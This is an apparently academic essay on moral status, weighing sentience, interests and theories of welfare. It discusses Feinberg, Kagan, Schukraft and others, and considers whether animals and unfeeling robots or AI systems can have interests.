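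Leonard Dung, in *Preserving the Normative Significance of Sentience*, thinks there are few borderline cases like the crow. He thinks our many ordinary beliefs about how consciousness is connected with behaviour and the brain can settle which physical process the word "consciousness" refers to. He accepts that a few cases would stay unclear, but points out that the same is true of preferences, reason and every other plausible ground of moral status. Our duties can have unclear limits too. Perhaps someone ought to give $10 a month to charity but has no duty to give a million, and there is no exact cent at which the duty stops.

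Kammerer (2024) replies in *Sentientism still under threat* that our ordinary beliefs about consciousness conflict. Many people think that a nation whose citizens passed messages in the same pattern as brain cells would not itself be conscious. This suggests that consciousness depends on what brains are made of. But many also think they would stay conscious if silicon parts that did the same job gradually replaced their brain cells, which suggests that it doesn't.

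Kammerer compares us to someone who often meets a man called Bob, without realising that Bob is a pair of identical twins who are never seen together. This person firmly believes there is only one Bob, but his belief doesn't determine which twin he is talking about.

This is a good reply to the idea that our beliefs must pick out a single process, but it leaves open how often the difference would matter. Both philosophers could accept that a few animals are borderline, and how many there are depends partly on how animal brains work.

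Dung also defends the claim that we know pain is bad. People can reliably tell whether they have a headache even if they are wrong about what headaches are. He thinks we judge a headache to be bad in a similar way. The judgement amounts to "Whatever this is, this is really bad", which doesn't depend on whether pain is physical.

Kammerer answers that this knowledge was supposed to be exceptionally certain. A single mistake in the Bible should worry someone who thinks it is infallible, but not someone who thinks it contains some historical truth. He adds that sentientists need to know both that conscious pain is bad and that it is much worse than the most similar unconscious process. Nobody has felt an unconscious process, so we can't make this comparison just by paying attention to our pains.

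Kammerer is probably right that we should be a little less certain, but it is hard to find anything better to rely on. He suggests that pain is bad because the animal wants it to stop. This faces the same objection as Wilcox's account, which is that a hen seems to want the pain to stop because it hurts. Kammerer can reply that this impression also comes from a source we shouldn't trust. But if we ignore the impression, it is unclear why a hen's frustrated desire should matter more than a thermostat's failure to heat a room. He mentions that on some views even bacteria have very simple desires, and he would give more weight to more complex desires. That would bring back the problems with degrees of moral status.

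### Whether all who feel are equal

Even if every sentient animal has moral status, they may not all have the same status. Alasdair Cochrane argues in *Sentientist Politics* that all sentient animals have equal moral worth. He thinks moral agency is a poor basis for equality, because some people have more of it than others. He bases equality on having interests instead, because a being either has interests or doesn't, and all sentient beings have them.

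Jorge Valadez, in *Problems with Sentientist Politics*, replies that sentience varies as much as agency does. Cochrane says that sentient animals have a sense of themselves, experience the world from their own perspective, and can suffer and enjoy things. Valadez argues that these traits take very different forms. Probably all sentient animals are aware of their own bodies, since otherwise they might eat parts of themselves. But chimpanzees keep track of alliances, favours and grudges, while chuckwalla lizards barely interact except to mate.

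Some animals also seem to be aware of their own mental states. Researchers rewarded a bottlenose dolphin called Natua for telling high sounds from low ones, gradually made the sounds more alike, and let him skip trials. Natua answered the easy trials quickly but hesitated over the hard ones and often skipped them, which suggests that he knew when he was unsure. Valadez also thinks that chimpanzees abused when young can suffer lifelong trauma, partly because they can relive past events, and that frogs and snakes probably can't suffer such trauma.

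Valadez finds a mistake in Cochrane's logic too. Using an example from Federico Zuolo, he points out that a person either has money or doesn't, but some people have much more money than others. Similarly, every sentient animal has interests, but some may have more interests, or stronger ones.

Valadez is right that equality doesn't follow from the fact that all sentient animals have interests, but this doesn't show that the animals are unequal. Cochrane could treat having interests as a range property, as Rawls treated the capacities of persons, but he would then have to explain why differences within the range don't matter. Some of Valadez's evidence also isn't about feeling. Natua can monitor what he knows, but it would be odd if this made his toothache count for more. Differences in suffering do matter, since confinement harms a gorilla more than a snake, but we can take account of them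 without giving the gorilla a higher status.

Valadez has a better argument, about a family lost in the wilderness who will starve unless they catch some fish. Cochrane would let them kill the fish because a fish has a weaker interest in staying alive. But Cochrane also says that all sentient animals have equal worth and that we shouldn't treat any of them as things for others to use. The family may not kill and eat a dying man, even if he has very little life left. So if they may kill the fish, its weaker interest in living can't be the whole explanation, and the fish doesn't seem to have the same protection as the man.

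Valadez concludes that sentient animals have different levels of moral status, based on how vulnerable they are and what they need to develop rather than on some having greater worth. This would help us decide how to use limited resources, but it doesn't explain why the man has more protection than the fish, since a fish may be just as vulnerable.

### Whether sentience is a human standard

Sentience withstands most of the objections people raise when they call a standard human-centred. Non-humans can meet it too, and humans don't seem to have chosen it because they rank highest by it.

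Humans might do very badly if we owed beings concern in proportion to their capacity for feelings such as pleasure and pain, a principle that Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2026) consider in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*. If an insect has only a millionth of the average human's capacity, the world's insects, of which there are about 10<sup>19</sup>, would together count for as much as 10<sup>13</sup> humans, more than a thousand times the number alive today. One of the two is tempted to accept that humanity doesn't deserve its usual priority, while the other would rather reject or qualify principles that imply this.

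Visitors who could reason but not feel might still complain that we had chosen a property we have and they lack. Pointing out that dogs and hens are sentient too wouldn't answer them, so we would have to give the argument about having a point of view. They might reply, as Delon would, that things can go badly for them even though they experience nothing.

The complaint about how people measure a capacity is more serious. We can feel only our own pains, so we look for signs in others that resemble our own. This can go wrong even with humans, as when doctors kept Kate Bainbridge on a breathing tube for months without sedation because they wrongly assumed that she wasn't conscious, a case Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong mention. The mistake is even easier to make about a crab, whose body is so unlike ours. Comparing brains can also mislead us. Only mammals have a neocortex, but Valadez reports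 that some birds are highly intelligent without one, perhaps because other circuits serve a similar function.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch suggests considering precautions for any animal that has a realistic chance of being sentient, if we know enough to identify what might harm it. He includes all adult vertebrates, as well as octopuses and crabs. This should reduce the harm we do by judging animals' sentience by their similarity to us. But as Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong point out, we can't decide which mistake to avoid through caution alone. Banning some kinds of fishing might spare fish a great deal of pain, or it might restrict people's freedom for no benefit.

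Better tests would reduce this problem, but if Kammerer is right about the crow, no test could eliminate it. Asking whether a crow is conscious would partly mean asking whether its brain works enough like a human brain, and nothing would determine how much likeness is enough. In these cases the standard itself would be human-centred, even though nobody intended it to be. If Dung is right, there is nearly always a fact about whether an animal is conscious, and its likeness to us is only evidence.

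## Interests as the ground of value

For Singer, sentience matters because a being that can't feel has no interests to consider. The capacity to feel makes it possible for things to go well or badly for a hen, but it isn't what makes her valuable. Our reasons to treat her well come from what would be good or bad for her.

Hearing works in a similar way. A loud party can keep a man awake only if he can hear it, but his neighbours should turn the music down because he needs to sleep, not because hearing is an admirable ability. Someone with sharper hearing may have a stronger complaint, but this doesn't make him more important.

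If the capacity to feel matters only in this way, we need to know which beings have anything to gain or lose, and how much. Nobody has to show that the capacity is so excellent that its owner deserves moral concern.

### Acting for something's sake

In *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations*, Feinberg (1974) argues that only beings with interests can have rights. He rejects the view, held by some of his opponents, that animals can't have rights because they can't claim them. A horse can't go to court, or even understand that someone has wronged it, but neither can a baby, and other people claim babies' rights for them. Similarly, if someone leaves money for the care of a dog and a trustee embezzles it, another person could press the dog's claim.

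Nobody could do this for the Taj Mahal. People may have a duty to keep it in good repair, but they do so for the sake of visitors or national pride, since nothing is good or bad for the building itself. Feinberg gives two reasons for thinking that a being without interests can't have rights:

1. It must be possible to represent anyone who has rights, and we can't represent a being that has no interests.
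2. Anyone who has rights must be able to benefit, and a being without interests can't benefit from anything.

Feinberg calls this the interest principle. It only identifies which beings could have rights. To conclude that dogs actually have them, we need the further premise that we owe dogs good treatment for their own sake, which he suspects most people already believe. His argument is about rights, but the second reason also supports the clause about interests in DeGrazia's definition of moral status.

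Plants are a harder case than buildings, because an oak grows according to its own nature, and Taylor thinks this gives it a good of its own. Feinberg disagrees, because he thinks interests are made of desires and aims, which require at least rudimentary beliefs. A dog that goes to the kitchen because it wants food must in some way expect to find food there. An oak has no such expectations, so on Feinberg's view it has no interests.

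Feinberg points out that "need" has two meanings. A car needs oil to run, but running out isn't bad for the car itself. A hungry child needs a meal in a different sense, because going without is bad for the child. He thinks trees need things like water only in the first sense, and that when we say a plant is flourishing, we often mean that it is doing what we want. For example, a gardener may pinch off dead flowers before they form seeds so that the bush produces more flowers. We say the bush is flourishing, although she has kept it from making seeds, as it naturally would.

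The example shows that we can confuse a gardener's interests with a plant's, but not that the plant has none. Taylor could say that the gardener made the bush look better but harmed it. So Feinberg's case depends on the claim that interests require desires and beliefs, and he doesn't apply this claim consistently. He doubts that a baby has the necessary mental equipment in her first few hours, but allows that her capacity to feel pain may be enough to give her an interest. If so, beliefs aren't necessary. He would do better to say that the oak has no interests because it neither wants nor feels anything.

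Feinberg also bases a newborn's right to grow up on the interests she will soon have. This doesn't help Ella with interests that depend on reason, but she already has an interest in not being in pain. Feinberg concludes, while admitting that it may seem shocking, that a patient who has permanently lost consciousness no longer has interests or rights, apart from any that come from wishes expressed earlier. We may still have duties to keep the patient alive, but they aren't duties to the patient. The same would be true of Floridi's Mary, who never had any wishes.

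### Three theories of welfare

Singer's principle of equal consideration requires us to give similar interests the same weight, whoever has them. To determine who has interests, we need a separate theory of welfare, which explains what makes a life go well or badly for the one who lives it.

Hedonists think only pleasure and pain do this. Desire theorists think a life goes well to the extent that someone gets what they want. Objective-list theorists think certain things, such as knowledge, friendship and freedom, make a life better whether or not anyone wants or enjoys them. The table applies these theories to an oak, a robot that pursues goals but feels nothing, and Ella.

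| | Pleasure and pain | Satisfied desires | List of goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak | No interests | None, unless growing towards light counts as wanting it | None on most lists, but some if the list includes healthy growth |
| Unfeeling robot | No interests | Some, if a being can want things without feeling anything | Perhaps some, such as knowledge or achievement |
| Ella | Interests in comfort and in not being in pain | Probably some, such as wanting to be held | Some, such as pleasure and affection, but fewer than most people |

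Hedonism gives the clearest answers, since it limits interests to beings that can feel. But one of Feinberg's examples suggests hedonism is too narrow. In it, people in a distant part of the country believe lies about a man and despise him for them. He never finds out, so his feelings aren't hurt, but Feinberg thinks they have still injured him. If he did find out, he would be upset because he already cared about his reputation, so the harm can't consist only in being upset.

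This is a good reason to think that desires matter, but a weaker reason to think that the robot has interests, because the man can feel and would mind if he knew. If a desire is just a state that combines with information to produce action, the robot has desires, and thwarting its aims could be bad for it, as Delon thinks. But in *Moral Status*, DeGrazia and Millum tie desire to feeling, much as Smithies does, so on their view the robot has no desires. Whether the same theory of welfare includes the robot therefore depends on what a desire is.

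If desires require beliefs, as Feinberg thinks, Ella may have very few desires. On a desire theory, a robot that plans its route across a warehouse could then have interests while an infant crying in pain has none. Almost nobody would accept this, so a desire theorist should either count the infant's wish for the pain to stop as a desire or add that pain is bad in itself.

List theories depend even more on the details. If knowledge is on the list, a robot that knows a lot of chemistry may seem to be doing well. Ladak (2023), in *What would qualify an artificial intelligence for moral standing?*, doubts that goods of this kind have much moral relevance if they don't matter to the being that has them. He suggests we should take an interest into account only if it matters to whoever has it. The oak fails this test because there seems to be nobody for water to matter to. Vulcans, who are conscious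 and have goals but never feel good or bad, seem to pass it.

Ladak is unsure whether beings with goals but no consciousness matter morally. He describes a case of Kagan's in which a scientist from Earth captures a robot from an advanced alien civilisation and plans to dissect it. The robots have plans and preferences but no experiences. The captive's mother begs the scientist to stop. Kagan thinks the dissection would be horrendous because the robots have agency. But Ladak points out that the scene is so emotional that we can't tell whether we are responding to their agency. If the mother had sent a short written objection instead, we might feel much less, although the robots' agency would be the same.

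Another way for a list theorist to exclude the robot is to say that knowledge and friendship are good only for beings with a point of view. The list would then specify what makes a life better, but not whose life can go better. Hedonism explains both at once, which is part of its appeal. The other theories need a separate account of whose life can go better, and that account determines whether the robot is excluded.

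### Asking the experts

For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, including specialists in digital minds, AI researchers, forecasters, philosophers and cognitive scientists. Fifty of them estimated how likely it was that a computer system could have the capacity for welfare without any capacity for subjective experience. The median estimate was 10 per cent, but the mean was 19.7 per cent because a minority thought it much more likely than the rest did.

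Respondents also estimated what share of all computer welfare in 2040 would belong to computers without experiences, assuming that someone had created a conscious AI system by then. The median of 49 answers was 2 per cent and the mean was 17.7 per cent.

Most of these experts doubted that anything could be good or bad for an unfeeling robot, though few seem to have ruled it out. But Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably has too many people who think digital minds are likely or important. Some participants said they had never thought about the question or couldn't understand it, and at least one took it to be about how much computers could help humans. Participants were also supposed to consider only systems with at least roughly a human's capacity for welfare, so someone who thought a simple robot could have very slight interests might have given a low figure.

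Their reasons are more informative than the figures. Those who thought welfare requires experience often reported only a strong conviction, and said very little about whether desires, goals or knowledge could be enough for welfare. Some who disagreed said that pleasure and pain are probably not the only things that make a life go well, but that may be true even if welfare requires experience.

### How much is at stake

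On an interest-based account, intelligence can make someone's interests larger, as it did when Ruth stood to lose her research. DeGrazia and Millum compare an adult human and a cat. Both have an interest in staying alive, but the human usually has more to lose, including projects, relationships and a future she has planned for. Being locked in a house for good would also usually harm the human more, because more of what she cares about is outside. So we can have a stronger reason not to kill or imprison the human, even if equal interests count equally.

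In Rethink Priorities' *Comparisons of capacity for welfare and moral status across species*, Jason Schukraft separates two ideas that people often confuse. A being's capacity for welfare is the range between the best and the worst its life can be. Its moral status, as he uses the term, is how much a given amount of its welfare matters. Two travellers may get different amounts at a bank because one has more money to change, which is like having a greater capacity for welfare, or because the bank gives them different exchange rates, which is like having different moral status.

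The range depends on what we mean by "can". If we consider only what can happen to a pig who will never leave a narrow crate, her life can only go badly, and the crate seems to reduce her capacity. If we include what could happen if a god gave her a superhuman mind, her capacity is enormous. Schukraft avoids both results by considering only the normal variation within the pig's species. This is sensible for a charity deciding whether to help pigs or fish, but we couldn't use it to work out what Ella stands to lose, because her life can't contain everything that a typical human life can.

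It is also unclear how much intelligence widens the range of what an animal can feel. Singer thinks a human dying of cancer is likely to suffer more than a mouse, partly because the human anticipates and understands more. But Schukraft points out that intelligent animals may need only faint pain to learn to avoid danger, while less intelligent ones may need stronger pain. He accepts that this concerns how much animals usually feel, not how much they could feel, and he still thinks complex minds make new kinds of joy and suffering possible.

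The answer also depends on the theory of welfare. Many list theories count wisdom and friendship as goods, but a frog can't be wise, and a solitary octopus may never have a friend. Desire theories don't favour humans so clearly. A bee might want to visit every flower in a meadow, and a praying mantis's desire to mate might be stronger than any desire a human has ever had. But having many satisfied desires can't be all that matters. Derek Parfit imagined an addict who wants a drug every few minutes and always gets it, and few people would envy this life.

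### Counting the same fact twice

Schukraft multiplies a being's welfare by its moral status, which ranges from 0 to 1, and calls the result "status-adjusted welfare". If all sentient beings have the same status, the multiplication changes nothing. If they don't, it could count a being's lesser capacity twice.

Suppose a vet has enough of a drug to treat either one woman or five dogs for the same disease. The figures here are invented. The woman's capacity for welfare is 100 and each dog's is 25. Without the drug, the woman would lose 40 units of welfare and each dog would lose 10, because the dogs' lives contain less that the disease could spoil. In the last row, someone also gives each dog a moral status of 0.25 because its capacity is a quarter of the woman's.

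| | One woman | One dog | Five dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare lost without the drug | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Loss multiplied by moral status | 40 | 2.5 | 12.5 |

If we count the dogs' lesser capacity once, the five dogs together lose more than the woman, so the vet should treat the dogs if only the total loss matters. If we count it twice, the vet should treat the woman. It would take more than four dogs to outweigh her on the first count and more than sixteen (four times four) on the second. The gap grows quickly for simpler animals. If an animal had a hundredth of her capacity and lost a hundredth as much, it would take more than a hundred of them on the first count and more than ten thousand on the second.

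Like the doubling of Ruth's loss, the last row needs a separate justification, because the first row already accounts for the fact that a dog's life can contain less. A small capacity doesn't seem to justify it, just as having less money to change doesn't justify giving a traveller a worse exchange rate.

People may find it obvious that the vet should treat the woman because they think that small losses to many individuals don't add up to one large loss, or that the figures underestimate what she would lose. Neither reason requires a dog's welfare to matter less than an equal amount of hers.

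Schukraft suggests that we can avoid counting capacity for welfare twice if it doesn't determine moral status. Something else, such as the capacity for rational choice, might determine it. This avoids the double counting, but we then have to explain why an animal's pain should matter less because the animal can't make rational choices.

### Kagan's hierarchy

In his 2019 book *How to Count Animals, More or Less*, Kagan argues that equal interests of unequal beings should count unequally. He calls the opposing view, which Singer holds, unitarianism. Kagan, in *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*, summarises one of his main arguments, which is roughly this:

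1. The features that make beings count morally come in degrees, so some beings have more of them than others.
2. Unless something prevents it, beings with more of these features count for more.
3. So, unless something prevents it, some beings count for more than others.

Kagan thinks this explains why people count for more than dogs, and dogs for more than fish. He doesn't mean to excuse the way we treat animals now, which he calls "a moral horror of unspeakable proportions".

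Premise 2 is doubtful if interests are what matter. Sharper hearing can make a loud party worse for someone, but we don't then give his complaint extra weight because his hearing is sharper. A greater capacity to feel should work the same way.

Kagan has a better argument, which Schukraft also discusses. Many people think that inequality is bad in itself, or that we should give priority to whoever is worse off. Suppose a mouse's welfare can reach 10 and a human's can reach 100. A mouse at 9 is much worse off than a human at 90, so if mice have the same status as humans, the mouse's position seems a serious injustice. Kagan can't take this seriously. In another of Schukraft's examples, the human is at 10, far below what a human life could be. The mouse, at 9, is still slightly worse off, so it seems we should help it first, even though it is doing almost as well as a mouse can.

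Moral status could solve this problem. If a mouse has a tenth of a human's status, we could treat its wellbeing of 9 as equivalent to 90 in a human, and the person at 10 would have the stronger claim. But we could get the same result without ranking anyone if we gave priority to whoever falls furthest short of the best life they could have. The person also has ninety units to gain and the mouse only one, and a large enough difference in benefits would favour the person even if they had equal status. The argument creates a difficulty for people who value equality for its own sake, but it doesn't show that a mouse's pain matters less than an equal pain of ours.

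DeGrazia and Millum think anyone who holds a view like Kagan's has to explain why being a person should make someone's suffering matter more than a cat's equal suffering. We can't say that the person has more at stake, because the example rules that out. This brings back the original charge of arbitrariness. DeGrazia and Millum also object that such a view would rank some people above others.

Kagan accepts more of this than most philosophers would. He allows that beings with greater capacities than ours might count for more. He also expects people with the most severe cognitive impairments to have a lower status than other people, although the fact that they could have been persons may raise it somewhat. He thinks any difference in status between Ruth and Tom would be too small to matter in practice, and both would probably fall into the same broad level in his scheme. But if their pains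 are equal, even a tiny difference in how much they count seems wrong.

In *All Animals are Equal, but Some More than Others?*, a review essay on Kagan's book, Van der Deijl and a co-author reject two of his other premises, that moral standing ultimately rests on agency and that unitarianism demands too much of us. Giving animals a lower status might not make morality much less demanding. Even if a wild mouse counted for only a tenth as much as a person, there are so many mice that helping them could take up all our time. The limit on our duty to help is more likely to be how much anyone can reasonably ask of us.

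People can accept equal consideration without thinking that we may sacrifice anyone whenever this produces more welfare overall. DeGrazia and Millum give persons rights that protect them from such sacrifices. They imagine Abe, a new father and former rower, whose country makes him leave home to train for the Olympics. This would wreck the family life he has planned, and they think people need rights so that they can carry out such plans securely. They hold that animals with some awareness of themselves over time also have rights, though weaker ones, and that animals with no such awareness have none.

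This is more plausible than saying that Abe's headaches matter more than a cat's, because it connects the protection to what he would lose without it. But who gets the strongest protection still depends on a capacity, and Ella will never have long-term plans. DeGrazia and Millum think that some humans who aren't persons should have rights too, for other reasons. Anyone who agrees has to explain why those reasons apply to Ella and not to a cat with a similar mind.

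### Where interests begin

An interest-based account deals well with the charge that the choice of property is arbitrary, because if something is bad for a dog, that plainly gives us a reason to prevent it. The account also includes Ella without appealing to her species or to what she might have been, and it lets us compare what she and a dog stand to lose without deciding which is the better kind of being.

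The account still needs a line between beings with interests and beings without them. If interests shrink gradually as minds get simpler, it won't matter much exactly where the line falls, for the same reason that it didn't matter much to Kagan exactly where autonomy begins.

The line matters far more when a being is complex and people disagree about what kind of thing can have interests. Suppose Kagan's alien robots feel nothing but have plans that extend over centuries. Their interests may be larger than ours if a being can have interests without feeling anything, but otherwise they have none. As with unfeeling ants, measuring their abilities more precisely wouldn't settle whether they have interests.

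Objective lists raise a different problem, because humans wrote them. They usually include friendship, knowledge, virtue and the appreciation of beauty, all of which humans are unusually good at getting. If an octopus scores badly because it has no friends, we may be treating its solitary life as a poor version of ours, even though the octopus may not be missing anything.

One solution is to have a different list of goods for each kind of animal. Richard Kraut, for example, says that flying without obstruction is good for birds. Schukraft objects that flying seems good only because it lets birds do things such as find food and escape predators, and that free movement helps fish in much the same way. He prefers to apply a single theory to every species and accept that some goods are out of reach for some animals.

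A single theory makes it easier to compare a bird with a human, but we should apply the same test to human goods. If flying is good for a bird only because of what it leads to, we can ask whether knowledge is good for us only because it is useful and we enjoy having it. Anyone who answers that knowledge is good in itself, even when it is useless and dull, would have to explain why flying isn't also good in itself.
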